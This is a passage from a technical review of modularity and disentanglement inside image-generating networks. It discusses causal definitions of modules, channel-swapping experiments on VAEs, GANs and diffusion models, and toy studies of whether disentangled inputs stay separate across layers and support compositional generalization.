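with the output ((v₁ + v₃)/2, v₂). By itself v₁ is not a module, because it always equals v₃, but v₁ and v₃ together are one. Oddly, overwriting v₁ alone with any number from 0 to 1 still gives a valid output. The average of two permitted values is itself a permitted value. So Proposition 2 has no converse: a group can fail the product test even though every intervention on it is faithful.

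The same redundancy is likely to prevent exact modularity in large networks. A layer fed by K latent inputs has a support of at most K dimensions. Exact modularity requires that support to be the product of the module's support and the support of the rest of the layer, so their dimensions can sum to at most K. If the module and the rest each carry enough information to recover all the latent inputs, their dimensions sum to 2K, and exact modularity is impossible. A layer with thousands of values and a hundred latent inputs can easily contain such duplication.

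Besserve and colleagues prove that the right grouping of neurons can be recovered in one simple model. Each latent input feeds its own group of hidden neurons through random weights, and the image is the sum of the groups' contributions. The groups may affect overlapping sets of pixels, but each must have at least one pixel that no other group affects. A researcher intervenes on every neuron and records which pixels change. According to their Proposition 3, the groups are then modules with probability one, and they can be found by non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks a table of non-negative numbers into a few non-negative patterns. The model is modular by construction, because the groups share no latent ancestors. The proposition therefore supports using the method to find existing modules, but gives no reason to expect modules in a trained network.

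The definition also doesn't fix how finely to divide a layer. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) offer a rule for the analogous problem with latent factors. Like Besserve and colleagues, they define factors by their effect on the output, not by their statistics. In the simplest version, two factors are independent if they affect separate sets of pixels, and a factor is irreducible if it can't be split into parts that are independent in this sense. They prove that a learned decoder whose factors also affect separate pixels must recover the true irreducible factors, apart from their order and reversible changes within each one. Hair and pose affect many of the same pixels, so faces need one of the paper's looser definitions of independence, which allow some overlap.

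### Valid changes that mix properties

A valid output need not be the change that anyone wanted. Keep the hidden layer of the power network, but give it an output layer that undoes the power:

y₁ = v₁ and y₂ = v₂^(1/(1 + v₁)).

The output is now (z₁, z₂), so the inputs are disentangled. The hidden layer is unchanged, so v₁ and v₂ are still modules. For the input (0, 0.25), the hidden values are also (0, 0.25), and overwriting v₁ with 1 changes the output to (1, 0.5). If y₁ is hair colour and y₂ is pose, changing the module for hair colour has also changed the pose.

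Besserve and colleagues give a stricter definition in an appendix, which rules out this case. A property is disentangled if all the transformations that change only that property act through the same group of hidden variables. Two properties are disentangled from each other if their groups do not overlap. In the network above, changing only the hair colour, from (0, 0.25) to (1, 0.25), changes the hidden values from (0, 0.25) to (1, 0.0625). Both hidden variables have to change, so hair colour is not disentangled even though v₁ is a module.

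This notion is much closer to what someone editing a network needs, but it requires a person to specify the property first. Besserve and colleagues wanted a definition without that subjective choice. They define a module by valid outputs rather than by what the outputs depict, so they can search for modules without labels.

### Faithful outputs and new combinations

Besserve and colleagues introduce their work with the hope of extrapolation, such as placing an object against a background where it has never appeared, as people do when they imagine an elephant in a china shop. But a faithful intervention can only produce outputs that the unaltered network could also produce. If the unaltered network could never generate an elephant in a china shop, an intervention that generates one is unfaithful, and by Proposition 1 it is not disentangled either. They acknowledge that an unfaithful output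 may be either a useful extrapolation or an artefact, such as the result of driving a neuron to an extreme value, but their definition does not distinguish between the two.

The conflict is milder if the network's range extends beyond its training pictures. A generator may be able to draw an elephant in a china shop without having seen one there, and a hybrid showing that scene would be both new and faithful. But Besserve and colleagues describe a precise match between the network's range and the support of the data as a major goal of training. A network that achieved this could still produce combinations missing from the sample by chance, but none that the source of the data rules out.

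In their later work, *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) use a different standard. They assume that the real process has two steps and that the network has learned two steps that reproduce the data perfectly, then alter the first step of each in the same way. The network extrapolates correctly if its altered outputs have the same distribution as those of the altered real process, whether or not the original network could have produced those outputs.

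Their example is a generator that marks two positions in one step and draws an eye at each in the next. Stretching the first step should move the eyes apart without changing their shape. Other pairs of steps produce exactly the same training pictures but give different results when the first step is stretched. In a one-dimensional version of this model, they prove that a learned solution extrapolates correctly only if it equals the true one up to a scale factor. This standard allows new combinations, but it requires knowing the true process, which nobody does for photographs of faces, so in practice they use a statistical check of how the two learned steps fit together.

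Another way to allow new combinations is to make an assumption about the form of the true process. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, distinguish the latent values behind the training pictures from those behind all possible pictures. They study decoders that compute one picture for each block of latent inputs and add the pictures together. Suppose the training data show two balls at various heights but never both high at once. If the true process is also additive and meets some further conditions, a decoder that reconstructs the training pictures perfectly will also draw both balls high correctly, because each ball appeared at that height in training. The new picture would still fail a test of faithfulness to a network whose range matched the training data, since that network could not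 produce it. The result depends on additivity, which fails when one object hides another.

### Pictures with more than one explanation

The counterfactual mapping starts from a picture and must recover the latent inputs that produced it, so Besserve and colleagues assume that no two lists of latent inputs give the same picture. They prove (Proposition 4) that this assumption is enough for bounded inputs, because the inverse mapping from pictures to inputs is then automatically continuous.

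This is a strong assumption. A generator that ignores one of its latent inputs violates it. Lachapelle and colleagues, who assume something similar, point out that pictures of two indistinguishable objects violate it too. One list of latent inputs may put ball A on the left and ball B on the right, while another swaps them and produces the same picture. Overwriting the hidden variables for ball A then moves the left ball in one case and the right ball in the other, so the intervention has no single effect on that picture.

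Much of the theory holds without the assumption that the latent inputs can be recovered from the picture. An experimenter normally knows which latent inputs went into a run, so doesn't need to recover them. The product test concerns only the hidden layer, and the argument that a module's hybrids are valid doesn't require going from the picture back to the latent inputs. However, an intervention can no longer be described as a transformation of pictures. Matthes and colleagues also assume less in their theorems on latent factors, which allow different settings of the factors to give the same picture as long as nearby settings give different ones and the space meets some conditions on its shape.

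### Symmetries in place of interventions

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed a rival definition in the same month that Besserve and colleagues first released theirs. It starts from symmetries, which are changes to the world that preserve an object's identity. In the paper's example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and it reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the grid. These changes form a mathematical group, since any two combine into another and each has an inverse that undoes it. The group splits into three independent subgroups, one for each kind of change.

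Let f take a state of the world w to its representation. Higgins and colleagues require that

g · f(w) = f(g · w)

for every symmetry g, so that changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then changing the representation. The representation is disentangled if it splits into subspaces, each of which responds to one subgroup and stays fixed under all the others. This has the same form as the equation for T and T′, although f runs from the world to a representation and g₂ runs from hidden variables to a picture.

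The two definitions classify rotations in three dimensions differently. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order. The group of rotations therefore does not split by axis, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of rotation belong in one subspace. Under the product test, however, they can be separate. If three hidden variables hold three successive angles of rotation, and their ranges are small enough that no orientation occurs twice, every combination is possible and each angle is a module.

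The causal and symmetry definitions also differ on hybrids. Overwriting the hair channels with fixed values destroys the old hair colour, so the operation has no inverse and cannot belong to a symmetry group. Besserve and colleagues present the symmetry definition as a special case of their own, and prefer theirs because it covers any continuous transformation and avoids the strong requirements of representation theory. The second reason applies mainly to a stricter version by Higgins and colleagues, which requires every symmetry to act linearly on its subspace, a condition absent from their basic definition.

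The symmetry definition also requires someone to choose beforehand how to split the group. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful split is given, and warn that some groups also split in ways that mix colour with position. They suggest that an agent could find the natural split by acting on the world and noticing what stays the same. A follow-up, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), argues that this interaction is necessary.

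### Robustness to changes in the data

In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) intervene on the factors behind the data and observe how the encoder responds. They call a process disentangled if its factors do not cause one another, even if a common cause links them. For example, a 3D printer may be able to print certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour still count as separate factors under this definition, because repainting an object does not change its shape. But the printed objects would fail the product test, because some combinations of shape and colour never occur. That test allows a common cause to make combinations rare, but not to rule any out.

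Their interventional robustness score measures whether an encoded variable depends on one factor alone. They hold that factor fixed, change all the others, and record the largest shift in the variable's expected value. They average this shift over the values of the fixed factor and divide by the largest shift possible when nothing is fixed. The score is one minus this ratio, so a variable that never moves scores 1.

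Suter and colleagues computed the robustness score for five kinds of variational autoencoder. The β-TCVAE scored highest, at 0.72, and the plain autoencoder lowest, at 0.33. The β-TCVAE came last on a standard score based on how useful each variable is for predicting each factor. One variable in another model was in the top 18% by that standard score but in the bottom 4% for robustness. It tracked the size of a shape almost perfectly on average, but it also changed a good deal when the shape moved or turned. The robustness score shows which factor a variable represents, but it needs data with labelled factors, which the product test does not.

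The formula also applies to the hidden variables of the toy networks. In the mixed network, v₁ scores 0.5 because it depends equally on both factors. In the network that applies a power and then undoes it, v₁ equals z₁ and scores the maximum of 1. It also passes the product test, yet overwriting it changes both hair and pose. The robustness score depends on what influences v₁, and the product test depends on which values can occur together, so neither is affected by how the later layers use v₁. To detect this fault, an experimenter has to overwrite the hidden variable and then measure each labelled property of the resulting picture.

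## How modular are trained image generators inside?

Besserve and colleagues applied their definition to trained generators by swapping groups of channels between two pictures. The swaps mostly produced plausible faces, which suggests that ordinary generators are partly modular, at least for properties tied to one region of the picture. Diffusion models have since replaced these networks. In one diffusion model, a small set of components often determines a property, but it is less clear that changing those components leaves other properties unchanged.

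### Hybrids and influence maps

An intervention is more likely to be faithful if it sets a group of channels to values they take in normal use. Besserve and colleagues get such values from another run of the network. They draw two lists of latent inputs at random, z₁ and z₂, and generate a picture from each. While generating the second picture, they record the values of a chosen group of channels, E, in one layer. They then run the network on z₁ again, overwrite E with the recorded values, and let the later layers produce a hybrid picture.

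To find out what a group does, they repeat the swap for many random pairs and average the size of the change at each pixel:

IM(E) = average over z₁ and z₂ of |hybrid − picture from z₁|.

This is the group's influence map. The absolute value keeps changes from cancelling when a swap brightens a pixel in one pair and darkens it in another. Averaging the map over all pixels gives a single number for the strength of the group's influence.

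The toy networks show what such maps can reveal if we let their inputs run from 0 to 1 and treat their two outputs as pixels. In the modular network, swapping the first neuron changes only the first output, by about 0.33 on average, and swapping the second neuron changes only the second output by the same amount. In the mixed network, swapping either neuron changes both outputs by about 0.23 on average. The two neurons therefore have identical maps, and a method that groups neurons by their maps would put them together. This grouping is correct because the whole layer is a single module.

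### Grouping the channels

Besserve and colleagues choose which groups of channels to swap by computing an influence map for each channel and merging channels whose maps are similar. Before merging, they smooth each map by averaging every pixel with its neighbours, then set the pixels above the 75th percentile to one and the rest to zero. This keeps the quarter of the picture where the channel has most influence.

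The results go into a table S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table as

S ≈ WH.

Each of the K rows of H is a template, a pattern of pixels such as the area around the face. W gives the weight of each template in each channel's map. Because no weight or pixel value can be negative, templates can only add to one another, which tends to make them correspond to parts of a picture. Each channel joins the group whose template has the largest weight in its map. This kind of grouping provably recovers the true modules in the simple random-weight model of the previous section. The researchers then swap all the channels of a group at once.

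Thresholding gives every channel ones in about a quarter of the pixels, whether the channel affects only the eyes or the whole picture almost evenly. The templates can therefore look like separate regions even when the channels' effects overlap a great deal. Swapping a whole group of channels and looking at the result is a better test.

The method also groups channels by where they act in the picture. If one channel changes the colour of the hair and another its length, they will probably end up in the same group. A channel for lighting or pose, which affects most of the face, has no natural group. Besserve and colleagues consider the approach reasonable for CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs, because its faces are aligned, with the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place. They expect that pictures without a fixed layout may need other techniques.

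### A variational autoencoder for faces

Their main test used a β-VAE that produced CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels from 128 latent inputs. They intervened on a layer with 64 channels about halfway through the decoder. With K set to three, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair.

They chose three groups by hand, but supported the choice with a stability test. They split the channels' influence maps at random into three equal parts and ran the grouping twice, each time on two parts, with one part common to both runs. With three groups, the runs gave the same label to more than 90% of the shared channels. Agreement dropped considerably with four groups, and k-means, a more standard clustering method, did worse. The test shows that the grouping doesn't depend much on which channels go into it, but not that the groups are modules or that a second network trained on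 the same photographs would have the same three.

The hybrids are better evidence for modules. Swapping the face group gave the first picture the second picture's facial features but kept the first picture's hair. The result also had no visible seam, but this is weaker evidence than the separation of face from hair, because the later layers might blend almost any mixture of channels into something smooth.

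The groups were not cleanly separated, however, because some channels had influence maps that spread over the areas of several groups. Besserve and colleagues could leave these channels out, but swapping the remaining ones then changed the picture less. Larger groups generally had more influence, roughly in proportion to their number of channels. This relationship was weaker in the layer closest to the picture, where groups of the same size differed more in influence.

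These results are little help in judging whether disentangling the inputs helps. Besserve and colleagues list a β of 0.0005, while the usual values are above one, but they don't say how they scaled the two terms of the objective. A picture of this size has 12,288 colour values. If the reconstruction term is the squared error averaged over those values, and the KL term is a sum over the latent inputs, then 0.0005 corresponds to a β of about 3 in the usual formula with an output noise of variance one. If the reconstruction term is a sum instead, it corresponds to 0.00025. The KL penalty could therefore have been fairly strong or almost absent.

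They also tried a network with β divided by ten. Its pictures were better overall, but the hybrids looked slightly more artificial, with the hair of one original faintly overlaid on the hair of the other. Weaker disentanglement of the inputs may have produced poorer modules, but this comparison can't establish that, because they did not measure how disentangled either network's latent inputs were and they judged the hybrids by eye. Lowering β also shifts the objective towards reconstruction, which could affect the hybrids in other ways. Testing the idea would require a series of networks that differ in how disentangled their inputs are, with a modularity score for each.

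### Three generative adversarial networks

Besserve and colleagues repeated the procedure on DCGAN, an early convolutional adversarial network, also trained on CelebA. Three groups were again the most stable choice, but they made less sense. One group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so a group can produce plausible images without matching anything a person would want to edit separately.

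BEGAN, a later adversarial network that generates faces, has skip connections, which carry values past some of its layers. Because values can bypass a single layer, the researchers had to intervene on two successive layers, as the definition would suggest.

For BEGAN, they also measured the quality of the hybrids with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This metric passes two sets of pictures, here 10,000 each, through an image classifier and measures how much the average and spread of the classifier's features differ between the sets. The researchers divided every distance by the distance between real photographs and ordinary generated faces, so ordinary faces score 1. The hybrids' distances from real photographs were 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16, depending on which of the three groups the researchers had swapped. Their distances from the ordinary generated faces were much smaller, from 0.04 to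 0.10.

These numbers are encouraging, but the FID is a loose test of modularity. It compares whole sets, so a small share of impossible faces would hardly affect it. A swap that did nothing would score 1, but a perfect module could score worse, because swapping breaks correlations such as the one between skin colour and hair colour. The set of hybrids then has a different distribution even though every face in it is possible.

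BigGAN was the most ambitious case, since it generates pictures of the many kinds of object and animal found in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Besserve and colleagues took a trained BigGAN and, without retraining it, swapped groups of channels between classes, such as koalas and teddy bears, at four depths in the network. Some hybrids looked roughly like a teddy bear in a koala's usual surroundings. A swap between a cockerel and an ostrich produced a bird with some of the shape of each. Quality varied with the layer and the group of channels swapped, and a classifier tended to be less certain about the poorer pictures.

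Besserve and colleagues suggested using such hybrids to test whether classifiers recognise an object by itself or rely on its surroundings. Four classifiers each labelled three of the teddy bears in koala settings, and eight of the twelve labels were "koala". They took this as a sign that some classifiers depend on context. But a hybrid may also contain traces of the koala itself, which would make the label partly right. Three pictures are also too few to rank the classifiers.

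The BigGAN pictures also don't clearly meet the definition of a module. The network normally receives one class at a time, so without alteration it would probably never produce a bird that is half cockerel and half ostrich. If so, the intervention is not faithful. BigGAN also feeds its latent inputs directly into every block, so a swap in one block doesn't replace the information that later blocks receive. The experiment demonstrates a way to edit pictures and make new combinations, but it provides less evidence about whether BigGAN's hidden layers are modular.

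### Units for objects and channels for styles

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found separable parts in adversarial networks that generate scenes, starting from labelled objects instead of unlabelled regions. They first used an image segmentation program to mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object, such as trees or doors, and looked for units (here, single channels) whose activation maps matched the marked areas. They then forced sets of these units off or on and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared, averaging over many pictures and positions.

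This method finds an object wherever it appears in the picture, so it doesn't need aligned photographs. According to *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a summary of the same research, it also identified units that caused visible flaws, and removing those units improved the pictures. However, the main causal measure is whether the target object appears, which doesn't guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same. Forcing a unit to a fixed value is also riskier than copying a value from another run, because the network may never produce that value together with the layer's other values.

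Bau and colleagues also tried inserting objects into new surroundings. They could add a door to a building but not to the sky. The later layers evidently use the context, so the effect of changing the door units depends on the values of other units. This makes the pictures more realistic and doesn't violate the product test, but someone who edits the door units can't predict the result from those units alone.

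The most direct comparison between order in a generator's inputs and order in its hidden layers comes from StyleGAN, an adversarial network that was among the best image generators around 2020. StyleGAN first turns its random latent inputs into an intermediate code, w. A different learned map at each layer then converts w into style values, which adjust that layer's channels (*StyleFusion*, 2021). The space of these values across all layers is called StyleSpace.

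*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) introduced attribute dependency, a score for how much other attributes change when someone edits a target attribute. Edits to single style values had significantly lower dependency than edits to w, and also lower dependency than edits to an extended version of w that can differ from layer to layer. Typically, only a few style values controlled any one attribute, and some changed a small area of the picture with no visible effect elsewhere.

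In StyleGAN, variables inside the network are easier to change separately than the code that feeds them. The mixed toy network has the opposite arrangement, with separate inputs and mixed hidden variables. The architecture may explain much of the difference, because w goes to every layer, while each style value acts at one place in one layer. The researchers selected the style values that best controlled the attributes of interest, so their results show that StyleGAN contains some well-separated controls, not that a whole layer divides into modules.

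### Swapping parts of a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model takes random noise and a prompt as inputs. It runs the same network at every denoising step, so every hidden variable takes a new value each time, and a change at an early step affects all later ones.

The inputs of these models are not well disentangled. *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used generators, produce noticeably different backgrounds when two prompts name different objects but describe the background identically, even if both images start from the same noise. The paper attributes this to cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the picture. The named object can affect layout, lighting and texture at every step, and these small effects accumulate.

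One remedy is to improve the inputs. *SAEdit* (2025) changes the numerical codes of individual words in the prompt and uses the diffusion model only to render the image. A user can then gradually strengthen one attribute while preserving the rest of the picture. Because this method works with any generator that uses the same text encoder, it can't show how the generator is organised inside.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) made swaps inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium much like those of Besserve and colleagues. That model is one of the newer flow-based models, which are distinct from the normalizing flows described earlier. They predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy picture, instead of the noise. Yamamoto and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and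 a blue door, and generated both pictures from the same noise. They then searched 1,375 components for those responsible for the difference. The components were mostly attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture or from the prompt to the picture, together with the small subnetworks that process each position separately.

To rank the components, they trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's activations at the sixth of 28 steps. They used this model to estimate how much each component pushed the answer from "blue" towards "red". Then they replaced the highest-ranked components' outputs in one run with those from the other run, at every step. They used a separate AI model to check which of the two values the new picture showed, and counted broken pictures as failures.

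Swapping four components succeeded in 56% of cases, averaged over five attributes with 16 pairs of prompts each. Swapping 16 raised the rate to 81%, and swapping 32 raised it to 86%. Swapping random components of the same types succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. This is strong evidence that a small part of the network can determine an attribute, since 32 components are just over 2% of those on the list.

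The success rate of the swaps by Yamamoto and colleagues is weaker evidence that the part is a module. In the experiments of Besserve and colleagues, the two original pictures were unrelated, so a swap could bring in many unwanted changes. The paired prompts of Yamamoto and colleagues differ in one attribute and share the same noise, so most other properties should be similar in both runs, leaving much less for a swap to change by accident. The judge also recorded the subject, style, setting and framing of every picture, but the success rate was based only on the target attribute.

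The groups for different attributes also overlap. The position-by-position subnetworks in the early layers, especially the first, ranked high across attributes, while most other high-ranking components varied by attribute. These groups therefore don't meet Besserve and colleagues' stricter definition, which allows no overlap, although a different choice of groups might.

Some of the separation may be in time. At step six, the language model could already answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but it became much better at questions about texture, clothing and colour in later steps. Yamamoto and colleagues say this is consistent with a process that settles the scene first and the details afterwards. But they point out that a wrong answer at an early step might mean that the information was not there yet, or only that their language model failed to read it.

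Examples from *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) show that copying activations can disturb more than the intended property. The researchers copied the activations for the text from an image-editing run into a run that generates a picture from text alone. In one case, the edit added a traffic cone to a parking garage. Copying activations from the eighth block produced both the cone and the garage, but copying them from later layers produced a background that was no longer a parking garage. In another case, a church turned into a less coherent building. These are individual pictures, but they show that the side effects depend on the layer.

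Yamamoto and colleagues did control for side effects in a separate steering experiment. They trained small additions to the generator's weights to give pictures a certain look, such as a pencil sketch or heavy rain, and compared methods at the same average visual change. Under the tightest limit, their method produced the intended look in 41% of pictures, against 17% for an existing method called Concept Sliders. Under the loosest limit, the rates were 81% and 76%. Limiting the total change helps guard against side effects, but it doesn't show which other properties changed. The additions were also spread over the attention layers of 21 of the network's 24 blocks, so the method can work even if no separate part of the network controls the look.

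Another approach is to find new variables to edit instead of the network's own components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *D-Scope* (2026) uses this technique to steer diffusion models. According to *CASL* (2026), features learned without labels don't consistently match human concepts and have to be interpreted afterwards. CASL therefore adds labelled concepts to the training. Labels can make a feature easier to identify, but they don't ensure that it can be changed independently, a problem Mueller and colleagues also found in language models.

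## Do disentangled inputs stay disentangled inside the network?

The swaps in trained face generators could not show what a network does with perfectly disentangled inputs, because nobody had measured how disentangled those generators' latent inputs were. In 2025 Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a small generator two inputs that were separate from the start and following them from layer to layer. The two became harder to tell apart in the later layers, and the network failed to draw most of the combinations left out of its training. Larger networks with more varied training do better in both respects, but that evidence comes from reading the factors from a layer, which is easier than changing them separately.

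### Disentangled models and new combinations

One hope for disentangled inputs was that they would lead to compositional generalization, the ability to produce correct output for a combination of factor values when the training data included each value but not the combination. For example, a generator with one input for shape and another for colour should be able to produce a blue heart after training on only red hearts and blue squares.

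Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, found that disentangled representations were easier to interpret and let models learn some later tasks from fewer examples, but were not enough for the harder kinds of generalization. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether the failure arises in the encoder, which might put a new combination in the wrong part of the latent space, or in the decoder, which might draw the wrong picture even when the combination is in the right place. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, still describe the compositional abilities of standard disentangled models as extremely limited.

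Liang and colleagues used a decoder with no encoder and supplied its inputs themselves, so any failure must arise between the inputs and the picture.

### One bump at a chosen position

The network had to draw a single blurred spot, a two-dimensional Gaussian bump, at position (x, y) on a 28-by-28 grid. The main network had four convolutional layers, with 64 channels in each hidden layer and about 315,000 weights. Liang and colleagues also tried a fully connected network of similar size.

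Separate input neurons represent x and y. The simplest code uses two neurons, one whose activation rises with x and one whose activation rises with y. Another code uses 28 neurons for the possible values of x and 28 for those of y, and the neurons whose values are closest to the actual value are the most active. In both codes, changing x doesn't affect the y neurons, so the inputs are perfectly disentangled.

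The training pictures leave out a square block of positions, either in the middle of the grid or in a corner. The network is still trained on every value of x and every value of y, but not on the combinations inside the block.

The networks largely failed there, whichever code they used. Some drew part of a bump correctly near the edge of the block, where the bump overlapped with positions they had seen. Farther in, they drew several bumps at once, which tended to share either the x or the y of the requested position. Given the position (14, 14), for instance, a network might draw one bump at (14, 6) and another at (6, 14).

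Liang and colleagues explain this as a superposition of memorised pictures. They gave a network the requested x with the average of all the y codes from training, then the requested y with the average x code. The sum of the two pictures was close to what the network drew for the new pair.

They also compared the network's pictures with one another by how much their bumps overlapped. Let a be 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for y. A network that had learned the task should treat two positions as the same only when both coordinates match, which makes the similarity ab. The observed similarities looked more like

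a + b − ab,

which is 1 when either coordinate matches. The network had therefore kept x and y apart in one respect, since it could look up each of them in its training pictures. It had not learned to put them together. According to Liang and colleagues, a diffusion model that had to draw bumps made the same mistake in earlier work.

### Measuring separation layer by layer

Liang and colleagues took three measurements at each layer. The first was a linear probe, which predicts x and y from weighted sums of the layer's activations. Its score, R², is 1 when the prediction is perfect.

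The other two start from the Jacobian J of the layer's activations, which here has one column for x and one for y. Multiplying J by its own transpose gives a two-by-two matrix, g = JᵀJ. Its entries g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the two columns, and g_xy is their dot product, which is zero when the columns are at right angles. The quantity √(g_xx g_yy − g_xy²) is the factor by which the layer stretches a small patch of positions. If it varies a lot across the grid, the layer has warped the space of positions. The factorization score is

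1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

The score equals 1 when x and y move the activations in perpendicular directions. Its minimum is 0.5, reached when the two columns are identical or exact opposites, so a score of 0.6 is close to the worst possible.

Both the probe score and the factorization score fell with depth. The decline was mostly gradual, but factorization dropped more sharply in shallow networks with only two input neurons. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how quickly such a network has to expand two numbers into 784 pixels. The convolutional networks also warped the space of positions considerably, especially inside the missing block. The fully connected networks warped the block in the opposite direction, and their factorization declined more smoothly but further.

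A network could draw pictures without this decline. In a perfect picture of a bump well inside the grid, small sideways and upward shifts of the bump change the pixels in perpendicular directions because the bump is symmetrical, so the factorization score is 1. A linear probe can also recover x exactly by weighting each pixel's brightness by its column number. A network that had learned the task could therefore start and finish with perfect scores on both measures.

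The same example shows that these scores don't measure whether single neurons respond to one factor or both. Every pixel in the perfect picture depends on both x and y, yet the picture has a factorization score of 1, as does the hidden layer of the mixed toy network. The fall that Liang and colleagues measured therefore means that even the directions for x and y were merging, not just that neurons were sharing the two factors. But they did not swap hidden values between runs, as Besserve and colleagues did, so they did not test directly whether any group of hidden variables was a module.

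### An image-sized embedding for each input

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the network generalize. The first changes both the architecture and the objective. Each of the 56 input neurons has its own embedding, a 28-by-28 table of learned numbers, and exactly one neuron is active for x and one for y. The later layers generate the bump from the embeddings of the two active neurons. The network therefore turns x and y into separate pictures before combining them.

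The researchers write each embedding W as a sum of simple patterns:

W_ij = Σₙ λₙ vᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ uⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾.

Here v is a pattern down the rows, u is a pattern across the columns, and λ sets how strongly each pair of patterns contributes. The loss is the usual reconstruction error plus two penalties. The first is the entropy of the squared λ values after scaling them to sum to 1, which is smallest when only one pair of patterns contributes and the table therefore has rank one. The second is the variance of the entries of v and of u, which is smallest when all the entries in a pattern are equal.

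With both penalties, the embeddings turned into vertical or horizontal bands, and the network drew correct bumps in the missing block, even when the block was in a corner. Without the penalties, a network with the same architecture failed. The extra tables allowed it to keep x and y apart, but ordinary training did not produce that separation.

Liang and colleagues also tried each penalty alone. Networks with neither penalty had the lowest error on the positions they had trained on and the highest error in the missing block. The entropy penalty alone reduced the error in the block only marginally. The variance penalty alone reduced it a great deal but raised the error on the trained positions. Using both penalties gave the lowest error in the block and kept the error elsewhere low.

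Stripes and bumps both have rank one, so the entropy penalty alone can't favour stripes over memorised bumps. A stripe combines a constant pattern in one direction with a peak in the other, while a bump has a peak in both. The variance penalty is lower for a stripe because one of its two patterns is constant.

### Training pictures of a single factor

The second remedy changes the training data rather than the network. Liang and colleagues added pictures of stripes, each showing one coordinate without the other. A vertical stripe has a definite x but spans the full height of the picture, so the network receives −1 in place of y. An N × N grid has only 2N such pictures.

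A network trained only on stripes could already combine them in a new way. Given both coordinates, it drew a vertical and a horizontal stripe that crossed at the right place, but this made a plus sign instead of a bump. With a modest number of ordinary bumps from outside the missing block added to its training data, the network learned to keep only the crossing and drew proper bumps inside the block as well.

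Adding stripes greatly reduced the number of pictures a network needed before 90% of its outputs had the right coordinates. With bumps alone, that number grew roughly as N³, so doubling the picture's side length N multiplied it by about eight. With stripes, it grew in proportion to N. About 7N bumps and 2N stripes were enough, or about 250 pictures for a 28-by-28 grid.

In a network trained on stripes and 50 bumps, first-layer neurons responded in bands, each following mainly one coordinate, and neurons in later layers responded to particular positions. The first layer looks much more like a set of modules for x and y than anything in the original networks.

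It is harder to see how either method would work for photographs. A stripe can show x without y, but a photograph can't show a pose without also showing something in that pose. The embeddings also rely on position having a natural layout on the pixel grid, which hair colour lacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and do not claim that the methods work everywhere.

### Why x and y have to meet somewhere

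The plus sign shows why complete separation can't be the goal for every layer. Suppose that one part of a network handles x, another handles y, and each pixel simply adds their contributions, a(x) + b(y). Take a pixel that should have the value 1 when the bump is at (14, 14) and 0 when it is at (14, 5), (5, 14) or (5, 5). The first three requirements are

a(14) + b(14) = 1, a(14) + b(5) = 0 and a(5) + b(14) = 0.

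Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives a(5) + b(5) = −1 instead of 0, so no choice of contributions works, and a neuron has to mix x and y. A ReLU neuron can do this by subtracting 1 from the sum. It outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 where two stripes cross and 0 where there is one stripe or none.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) points out that a linear output layer on separate inputs can only add up one value for each component. Such a model generalizes perfectly when the task is a sum, but it can't fit the training data for other tasks, such as following a rule that depends on context. The paper also proves that a layer with random weights preserves the compositional structure of its inputs in the limit of infinite width. Nonlinear neurons therefore don't have to destroy this structure, so training and limited width are more likely causes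 of the erosion that Liang and colleagues found.

Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, puts a number on what an observer loses by keeping factors apart when they interact. In this work, an agent receives a series of noisy observations and has to infer the value of one factor, the goal. Several factors together determine how likely each observation is. An ideal joint observer keeps a probability for every combination of factor values. A naive observer has a separate belief about each factor and updates it without regard to the others. Factorization regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs about the goal,

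KL(B_joint ‖ B_naive).

Suppose two factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first observation shows only that they differ, and the second shows that the second factor is 1. The joint observer concludes that the first factor must be 0. The naive observer learned nothing about the first factor from either observation, so it still considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The factorization regret is log 2, or one bit.

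Schwarcz compared two kinds of recurrent network, which process observations one at a time and carry information forward. Besides the observations, both networks received a description of how the factors interact. The first network was fully trained and reached the accuracy of the joint observer. The second was an echo state network, in which the internal connections are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output. Its accuracy levelled off at that of the naive observer. The gap between the networks disappeared when only one factor was relevant. When two factors were relevant, both the naive observer and the echo state network often became more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated.

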